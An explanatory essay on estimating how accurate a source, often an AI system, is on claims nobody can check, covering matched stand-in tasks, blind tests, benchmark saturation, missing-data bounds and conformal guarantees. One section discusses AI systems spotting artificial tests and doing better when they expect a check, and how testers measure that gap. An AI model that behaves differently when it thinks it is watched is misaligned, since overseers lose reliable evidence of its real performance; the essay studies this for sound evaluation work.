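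The other is to compare how the source behaves on the two sets. A tester can put each question to an AI system 20 times, as Xu and colleagues did, and see how often it gives the same answer. If its answers agree 90% of the time on the matched tasks but only 60% on the target claims, the tasks are probably too easy for it. Equal agreement is weaker evidence that the two sets are equally hard. Xu and colleagues found that their model's confidence was distributed similarly over its right and wrong answers, and the SciPredict models were no better at identifying which of their answers were right.

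Suppose the 60 tasks pass these tests and the source gets 24 of them (40%) right, with a 95% range of about 29% to 53%. The expected number right among the 420 target claims then falls from 210 to 168, and the estimated accuracy on all 800 unchecked claims falls from 70.5% to about 65%.

### Tests that the source doesn't recognise

A source may work harder on a test than on ordinary questions. Crime laboratories have had this problem for decades. Most of their proficiency tests are declared, meaning that a fingerprint examiner knows the print came from a testing company and may take longer than usual or ask a colleague for a second look. In a blind test, a manager submits an invented case through the usual channels and the examiner treats it as real. The Houston Forensic Science Center runs blind tests in several disciplines, but they are uncommon elsewhere in the United States, partly because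 convincing fake cases take a lot of work to prepare.

Declared tests can also be easier than casework. A 2016 report by President Obama's council of science advisers quoted the head of the leading American testing company as saying that the forensic community prefers easy tests. In 2018, Koertner and Swofford used software to grade the quality of fingerprints from proficiency tests and routine cases, and found the test prints clearer. If examiners take more care over test prints and also find them easier, both effects make a laboratory's test record overstate its accuracy on real cases, and we can't tell from the record alone how much each contributes.

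A tester who can run both declared and blind tests can measure how being watched affects a source's accuracy. Suppose a source gets 92 of 100 declared tasks right and 84 of 100 equally hard blind ones. The eight-point gap has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so it could easily be luck. With 400 tasks of each kind, the standard error would be 2.3 points, and the same gap would be good evidence that the source does worse when it doesn't expect a check.

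AI systems can notice small clues that a task is artificial. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI agent that builds a test for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of a goal, and names the file "scheming_test.py". A human researcher would be unlikely to make that mistake, but might well write test questions that are tidier than real ones, with all the necessary information in one place. It is safer to copy the format of real requests, including their omissions, and to keep the tests a small share of the total. Researchers can then ask the source, or an outside reader, to flag suspected tests. If they flag one test in three but only one real request in 20, the tests are too easy to spot.

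### Extrapolating to longer tasks

Matched tasks are expensive, and the tester may be able to afford only short ones. Suppose a source is 95% accurate on tasks that take experts one hour, 88% on four-hour tasks and 75% on 16-hour tasks, and the target claims would take 64 hours.

The odds of being right are 19 to 1, about 7.3 to 1 and 3 to 1, so each quadrupling of the time multiplies the odds by about 0.4. On a log-odds scale, the three results lie almost exactly on the line

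log-odds = 2.93 − 0.92 × log₄(hours).

At 64 hours, log₄ 64 is 3 and the line gives log-odds of about 0.17, or 54% accuracy. With 100 tasks at each length, chance variation alone would give that forecast a 95% range of roughly 35% to 73%.

Other curves fit these results too. A straight line through the accuracies themselves falls ten points with each quadrupling and gives 66%. If each loss is instead six points larger than the last, going from seven points to 13 and then 19, the forecast is 56%. A theory can rule out some curves, but a simple one doesn't fit here. If every hour of work carried an independent 5% chance of a fatal mistake, accuracy would be 81% at four hours and 44% at 16. The source does much better than that, perhaps because it catches some of its own mistakes.

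But accuracy could fall sharply somewhere beyond 16 hours. An AI system might run out of room to keep track of its work, or a consulting firm might hand its longest projects to junior staff. Suppose accuracy follows the line up to 24 hours and then drops to 15%. This hypothesis matches the line on every task of 16 hours or less, so more results from those tasks can't show which is right, as with the truth and persuasion hypotheses. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of such a drop should forecast 0.8 × 54% + 0.2 × 15%, or about 46%, at 64 hours.

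Ten tasks of 32 hours each would be a far better test. If the line holds at that length, the source should get about 65% of them right, with only a 3% chance of getting three or fewer. If accuracy has dropped to 15%, that chance is 95%. But accuracy could still drop at 40 hours even if results at 32 are good, so only tasks as long as the target claims can test the forecast directly.

### Tests that have become too easy

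Once a source answers nearly every question on a test correctly, the test no longer shows how the source's accuracy falls as questions get harder. The top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, reached this point in September 2026. According to an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI (henry, 2026, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. When the tier appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%.

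Small differences between near-perfect scores correspond to large differences in ability. Going from 98% to 99% doubles the odds of being right, as does going from 50% to 67%. If a source gets 49 of 50 problems right, the 95% range for its accuracy is about 90% to 99.5%. On the line in the last example, that is the difference between a one-hour task and one of about 120 hours. If all the scores in a record are this high, almost any slope will fit them.

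Harder problems are easy to find in mathematics. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and four other systems solved none. These scores are low partly because the list excludes every problem that an AI had solved by August.

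In October 2026, OpenAI published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to an internal model, about 9%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that an earlier announcement had a success rate of 45%. Within a few weeks, leading systems scored 98%, 9% and 3% on three sets of very hard mathematics problems. The sets were chosen in different ways, and the systems and budgets also differed, but the spread is a reason not to extrapolate smoothly from a saturated test to open problems.

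Adamczewski and Bloom also fixed their list of problems before testing. This avoids what the mathematician Terence Tao calls reporting bias, where people hear about the problems AI solves but not the ones it tries and fails to solve. A tester who builds matched tasks should do the same, and should add harder tasks whenever the source starts getting nearly all of them right. The tester learns most about where the source's accuracy falls from tasks it gets right between about a fifth and four fifths of the time. First Proof's private problems may soon need replacing, since each of the ten was solved by at least one system in October.

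### Validating a stand-in

The main objection to this approach, from Bowkis and colleagues, is that only someone who can judge the real task can find out whether performance on a stand-in carries over to it. Their example is a researcher who wants an AI system to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. Nobody can grade such designs reliably, so the researcher trains the system to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests don't measure honesty, predicting them well proves little, and checking whether they do takes the same judgement that nobody had for the designs. The 60 matched tasks have the same weakness, because they match the target claims on four features but nobody can rule out a fifth that matters more.

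I think the objection is correct, but it only rules out proving that a stand-in is a perfect match. An imperfect match can still be good evidence. Bowkis and colleagues themselves recommend two kinds of stand-in for research on hard-to-judge tasks: tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't, and research completed after a model's training. With expert-judged tasks, a non-expert tester can't judge the answers, just as readers can't judge the target claims, although the answers are within what people already know. Nobody knew the results of the completed research when it began, although somebody later settled the question.

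Partial matching is most informative when the source does badly. If it gets 40% of the 60 tasks right, and the tasks are no harder than the target claims in any recorded way, then it could be right about 92% of the target claims only if some unrecorded difference made them far easier. That is possible but hard to believe of claims that nobody can settle. If the source had got 92% of the tasks right, it would be much easier to believe that some unrecorded difference made the target claims harder.

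The tester can also try the method on claims that have already been checked. Someone who hasn't seen the results could describe the 40 checked specialist claims, build matched tasks from that description alone, and use them to predict the source's success rate on the claims. The real rate is 80%, so a prediction of 78% would suggest that the method works for claims of that kind, while a prediction of 60% would show that the tasks were too hard. Repeating this in several domains tests the method itself, which a good result on one set of tasks can't do.

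Cotra makes a similar argument for sandwiching. If the same techniques help people at several skill levels, in several fields, match the judgement of better-informed people, there is no particular reason for the techniques to fail once a model becomes slightly better than the best expert. The argument is reasonable for a small step beyond the experts but weakens as the step grows, for the same reason that a forecast for 64 hours is safer than one for 1,000.

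Using several kinds of stand-in task guards against the weakness of any one kind, but only if they don't share a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues warn about this in AI safety research, where ten papers may all seem to support a conclusion but depend on the same unproven theory of how models behave. Ten sets of matched tasks would have the same problem if one team built them all from one description of what makes the target claims hard. It would be better for two teams to write descriptions and build tasks independently, and compare results only at the end.

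## Stating a range when some claims cannot be checked

If the matched tasks are a fair stand-in for the 800 unchecked claims, the source's accuracy on those claims is about 65%. A judge can also work out what the checks establish without assuming anything about the unchecked claims. The result is a range that is very wide at first, but the judge can narrow it with better evidence or with assumptions that readers can see and dispute.

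### Assuming nothing

The source was right on 184 of the 200 checked claims, so its total across all 1,000 claims could be anywhere from 184 (18.4%), if all 800 unchecked claims were wrong, to 984 (98.4%), if all 800 were right.

The economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, derives such bounds from the law of total probability:

P(right) = P(right | checked) × P(checked) + P(right | unchecked) × P(unchecked).

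The record supplies every term on the right-hand side except P(right | unchecked), which could be anything from 0 to 1. The range is therefore as wide as the unchecked share, here 80 percentage points. A longer record with the same share checked would not narrow it. Manski calls this an identification problem, to distinguish it from sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows.

In 1954 the statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested treating missing survey answers with similar caution. Cochran later decided that the resulting margins of error were too large to be useful. That is a fair complaint about a range of 80 points, but added assumptions can narrow the range. Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. A judge can therefore add assumptions one at a time and report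 the range after each, so that readers can use the narrowest range whose assumptions they accept.

### A random audit

Suppose checkers could settle 500 of the 800 unchecked claims if someone paid for the work, and cannot settle the other 300 at all. They draw 100 of the 500 by lottery, settle every one, and find that 70 are right. The source's accuracy on the 500 is then about 70%, with a margin of error of about 9 points either way. (The margin is nearer 8 points if one allows for the sample being a fifth of the whole group.)

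So about 350 of the 500 are right. The other 300 could all be wrong or all be right, which means the accuracy on the 800 lies between 350/800 (44%) and 650/800 (81%). Sampling error widens the range to 38% to 87%.

The checkers have to settle every claim they draw. If they gave up on 10 of the 100, those 10 could all be right or all be wrong, and the estimate for the 500 would become a range 10 points wide.

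Unlike the original record, the audit also provides a test of the earlier accuracy estimates. If the 300 are all unfamiliar specialist claims, the 500 consist of 240 routine claims, 140 familiar specialist claims and 120 unfamiliar ones. At the earlier estimates of 95%, 90% and 40% accuracy, about 402 of the 500, or 80%, should be right. If so, a random sample of 100 would contain 70 or fewer right claims less than 1% of the time. Either the audit sample contained unusually few right claims by chance, or the claims the checkers had settled were right more often than others of the same kind.

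A larger audit would reduce the sampling error but would not narrow the rest of the range. Even if checkers settled all 500 checkable claims, the range would still be 37.5 percentage points wide, because the 300 claims that cannot be checked are 37.5% of the 800.

### Assuming a direction

A judge can sometimes defend an assumption about which group does better, but not about how much better. Manski and Molinari (2020) made an assumption of this kind in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*. By April 6, 2020, Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its people, New York 1.7% and Italy 1.2%. Without assumptions about the untested, the range for the share of people infected was more than 98 percentage points wide in all three places.

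People mostly needed symptoms or contact with a known case to get a test. Manski and Molinari therefore assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested ones. They also allowed for missed infections by assuming that 10% to 40% of people who tested negative had the virus. The upper limits fell to 52% in Illinois, 65% in New York and 51% in Italy, while the lower limits stayed under 1%. These ranges are still wide, but they showed that the death rate among infected Italians was at most 8.6%, well below the 12.5% among confirmed cases.

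The matching assumption is that the source is right no more often on the 300 uncheckable claims than on the 500 checkable ones. The range for its accuracy on all 800 then narrows from 44–81% to 44–70%. The assumption seems reasonable if the 300 are uncheckable because experts can't settle them. It is less plausible if the only obstacle is a sealed archive, since the source might have had access to it.

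Random assignment can support another kind of assumption, that several groups have the same true rate. Manski gives an example in which three doctors' incomplete records put their patients' survival rates at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the three groups have the same survival rate, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%. Someone who randomly assigns a source's claims to several checkers can use the same method. The source's true accuracy will be nearly the same in each checker's share, and checkers who leave different claims unsettled will produce different ranges.

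### Assuming a size

A stronger assumption states how much worse the source does on claims that nobody can settle. Higgins, White and Wood (2008), in *Imputation methods for missing outcome data in meta-analysis of clinical trials*, express it as an odds ratio, the odds of success among missing cases divided by the odds among observed ones. Call this factor f. If p is the success rate in the audit, the success rate among the 300 is

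fp / (1 − p + fp).

A factor of 1 means that the missing cases are like the observed ones, and factors of zero and infinity give the worst and best cases. Higgins and colleagues prefer to apply the factor to the odds because this can never produce an impossible rate. Multiplying the audit's 70% success rate by 1.5 would give 105% for the 300, but multiplying the odds by 1.5 gives 78%.

| Factor | Accuracy on the 300 | Accuracy on the 800 | With the audit's sampling error |
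|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 44% | 38–49% |
| ¼ | 37% | 58% | 49–68% |
| ½ | 54% | 64% | 55–74% |
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 61–79% |
| Infinity | 100% | 81% | 76–87% |

Higgins and colleagues tried several factors on 17 trials of haloperidol, a drug for schizophrenia. Among patients with known outcomes, those on the drug were 1.57 times as likely to improve as those on a placebo. The ratio was 1.70 if missing patients had half the odds of improving that observed patients had, and 1.42 if they had double the odds. The evidence for a benefit disappeared only in the most extreme case, where every missing patient on the drug failed to improve and every missing patient on the placebo improved. A reader doesn't need to know the right factor if every plausible one leads to the same conclusion.

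### Choosing and defending the factor

The factor has to come from outside the data. Mavridis and White (2019), in *Dealing with missing outcome data in meta‐analysis*, suggest asking experts about numbers of cases instead of odds. Suppose 40 patients in a trial recovered, 20 didn't and 40 left without a result. If an expert thinks that 10 of the missing 40 recovered, the odds of recovery are 10 to 30 for the missing patients and 40 to 20 for those with results, so the factor is one sixth. A judge could tell specialists that the source got 70 of 100 claims right in the audit, then ask how many of the 300 claims they expect to be right.

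Evidence from similar claims is better still. If the 300 unchecked claims are on unfamiliar specialist topics, the matched tasks are the relevant evidence, and the source got 40% of those right. The odds of 40 to 60 are about 0.29 times the audit's odds of 70 to 30, which gives an accuracy of about 59% for all 800 claims.

The reason a claim can't be checked also matters. Higgins and colleagues counted patients who left a trial because the drug wasn't working as failures, and treated those lost to follow-up like the patients who stayed. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (2024) recommends similar reasoning when some outcomes are missing only because the study ended. Suppose 100 of the 300 claims depend on a sealed archive, and experts have tried and failed to settle the other 200. Using a factor of 1 for the first group and a quarter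 for the second gives an accuracy of about 62% on the 800 claims.

A quicker method is to find the tipping point, the factor at which a decision changes. Suppose a reader will use the 800 claims only if at least 60% of them, or 480, are right. If 350 of the 500 are right, at least 130 of the other 300 must be right too, which requires a factor of at least about a third. The judge then only has to decide whether a factor below a third is plausible. In this example, though, the audit is too small to locate the tipping point precisely. The true rate among the 500 could be anywhere from 61% to 79%, which would put the tipping point anywhere from about 0.9 to 0.1.

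People who know the tipping point may adjust their opinions to fit the conclusion they want. *On the use of the not‐at‐random fully conditional specification procedure in practice* therefore advises that neither the experts nor the people questioning them should know it in advance. *A framework for extending trial design to facilitate missing data sensitivity analyses* recommends collecting expert opinion before anyone sees the results, because it is hard to decide afterwards whether a tipping point is plausible. When assessing a source, this means agreeing on a factor before the audit.

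If that takes too long, the judge and the people who will use the estimate can agree on one most likely factor and several extreme ones. *Sensitivity Analysis for Not-at-Random Missing Data in Trial-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* includes this option and applies it to a British trial of a weight-loss programme with complete data for only 31% of its 537 participants. If missing quality-of-life scores were 10% lower than expected in both groups, the probability that the programme was worth its cost fell from 48% to 41%. If they were 10% lower only in the group that followed the programme, it fell to 4%. For judges comparing two sources, whether the same factor suits both therefore matters more than the size of the factor.

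### Acting on a range

A range can still guide a decision. Suppose relying on a right claim gains one unit and relying on a wrong one loses two. Relying on the source is then worthwhile only if it is right more than two thirds of the time. Someone who assumes that the 300 unchecked claims are like the audited ones will put the accuracy at 70% and rely on the source. But if the accuracy could be anywhere from 44% to 81%, relying on the source could lose about 0.69 units per claim, while not relying on it could forgo at most about 0.44.

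Manski recommends the minimax-regret rule, which is to choose the action whose worst shortfall from the best available action is smallest. Here that means not relying on the claims without further checks. The rule needs no probabilities for the values within the range, but it gives the extremes great influence. A reader who finds the lower extreme absurd should explicitly rule out very small factors.

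### Ruling out rare errors

Some uses require accuracy far above 81%. If a wrong claim about drug doses could kill someone, a hospital may want an error rate below 1 in 1,000. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explain a rule for surgeons: if n cases pass without a particular complication, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n. By the same rule, 100 checks without an error put the upper limit on a source's error rate at about 3%, and lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 checks without an error.

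A source with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass 3,000 checks without an error with probability 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 3,000 clean checks give about 95% confidence that a source's error rate is below 1 in 1,000. For 99% confidence, it takes about 4,600 clean checks. If the checkers find one error, they need about 4,740 checks in total for 95% confidence.

A source that meets the standard may still fail such a test. A source that averages one error per 2,000 claims would get through 3,000 checks without an error only 22% of the time. If checkers overlook half the errors, they need twice as many checks that find none. The checks must also be a random sample of the claims that matter.

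*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves a related limit on checking whether a model's stated confidence is accurate. If a model's stated error rate is 1 in 1,000 but it actually makes twice as many errors, no method can reliably detect this with fewer than roughly 1,000 checks. The number of checks needed is roughly one divided by the error rate, so better models take more work to audit.

### Conformal guarantees

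Because audits are expensive, people look for alternatives, such as conformal methods. These give each AI answer a score, such as the model's own confidence, and use a set of graded answers, called the calibration set, to find a threshold above which errors are rare. The user then accepts new answers that score above it.

These methods assume nothing about what the score measures, because their guarantee comes from symmetry. If a new answer is exchangeable with 99 graded ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 5% chance of being one of the five lowest. If new answers differ systematically from graded ones, the symmetry fails, and a guarantee calibrated on the 200 checked claims doesn't extend to the 800 unchecked ones.

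*Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) tested such guarantees on seven small open models solving school maths problems, using five kinds of score to rate their solutions. To certify with 90% confidence that at most 10% of accepted answers are wrong, while choosing among 20 possible thresholds, the method needs at least 51 accepted calibration answers, even if all of them are correct. The calculation is the same as in the rule for surgeons, with an allowance for trying 20 thresholds. With 67 to 158 calibration problems per model, the method often accepted nothing.

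A run in which the method accepts no answers counts as a success, because no accepted answer is wrong. In one simulation the method issued a certificate in only 0.4% of runs, and 69% of those certificates were wrong, yet it easily met its overall guarantee. The error rates behind the wrong certificates were usually only slightly above the target. A user who sees only issued certificates needs to know how often the method issues one.

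Balaji then applied thresholds from the maths problems to other benchmarks, which breaks exchangeability. In 45 of the 72 combinations of model, benchmark and score, the overall error rate on the new task was above the target, and the error rate among accepted answers exceeded the target in 40 of these. It did not exceed the target in any of the other 27. Filtering by the threshold typically made accepted answers only slightly less error-prone than the full set of answers to the new task.

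Exchangeability also breaks when someone generates many answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score. That answer may have scored well because the score overrates it. Balaji set thresholds on ordinary answers and applied them to the highest-scoring of up to 32. In one case, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 0.87 to 1.52 times the target, so with a 10% target, about 15% of accepted answers were wrong. In two other cases it reached 1.12 and 1.25 times the target, and in the fourth it hardly changed. The experiment covered only two models, but the mechanism is general.

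A developer can restore the guarantee by calibrating on answers that were also chosen as the best of 32, which makes the calibration answers and the new ones exchangeable again. In three of the four cases, the method then accepted far fewer answers, 0.5% or less. In the fourth, the score was good enough for selection to improve the model's answers, and the share accepted rose from 9% to 22%.

### Estimates without true labels

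Wang proves that no estimate of a model's accuracy made without checking any answers, whether from the model's confidence or from another model's opinion, can be reliable in every possible case. The theorem concerns calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer. Its calibration error is zero if 90% of its answers are right and 80 points if only 10% are. The questions, the answers, the stated confidences and the model's internal workings can be the same in both cases. Any method that uses only these then gives the same estimate in both, so it must be wrong by at least 40 points in one of them.

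Wang's general result is that the worst-case error of such an estimate is at least

min(L, 1) / 2,

where L limits how quickly the gap can change as the stated confidence changes. For L of 1 or more, this is 50 points. That figure requires a gap of 100 points, which only a model that claims complete certainty could have, so it is too high for most models. The argument with two worlds doesn't depend on it. Wang extends the result to a second model that judges the answers without access to the truth, since it too sees the same questions and answers in both worlds.

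Yet Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, found that a second model can help to predict errors. One model answers a question, and another reads the answer. The second model's surprise is

exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ),

where pₜ is the probability it gave to the answer's t-th word or word fragment, out of T. If it gave each one a probability of 1 in 50, its surprise is 50. On MMLU, the academic test, a wrong answer caused more surprise than a right one 73% of the time, averaged over 15 pairs of models. The first model's own uncertainty managed 59%, and guessing would score 50%.

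The method works when the two models make different mistakes. For one pair that was almost equally accurate on trivia questions, the figure was 42%, worse than guessing. Gorbett and Jana think that such models share gaps in their knowledge, so the second model doesn't rate the first one's errors as unlikely. In every pair they tested, the second model was at least as accurate as the first, so they have no evidence on whether a weaker model can check a stronger one, which is usually what judging the most capable systems would require.

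The two results are compatible because Gorbett and Jana's signal only ranks answers by how likely they are to be wrong. Even a perfect ranking of 800 claims wouldn't show whether 700 or 300 of them are right. Wang's theorem is also about the worst case, so it allows for worlds in which two models repeatedly agree on falsehoods. Real benchmarks are not like that, but Gorbett and Jana needed the true answers to find this out.

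Suppose a second model reads all 1,000 of the source's claims. Among the 200 checked ones, it accepts 150, of which 147 are right, and objects to 50, of which 37 are right. Among the 800 unchecked ones, it accepts 500 and objects to 300. If accepted and objected-to claims are right at the same rates as in the checked group, 712 of the 800 are right, or 89%. But if both models learned the same mistakes about unfamiliar topics, and only 70% of the 500 accepted claims are right, the total is 572, or 71.5%. The second model's verdicts are the same in both cases, so deciding between 89% and 71.5% requires checking some of the unchecked claims.

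Disagreement can still make those checks more efficient. Suppose the second model objects to 200 of the 500 checkable claims, and that 45% of these are right, against 87% of the other 300. Checking 50 claims drawn at random from each group, and weighting each group's result by its size, gives a margin of error of about 8 points, compared with 9 for 100 claims drawn at random from all 500. Without the groups, the same precision would take nearly 30 more checks. The estimate stays unbiased even if the second model's objections are unrelated to which claims are right.
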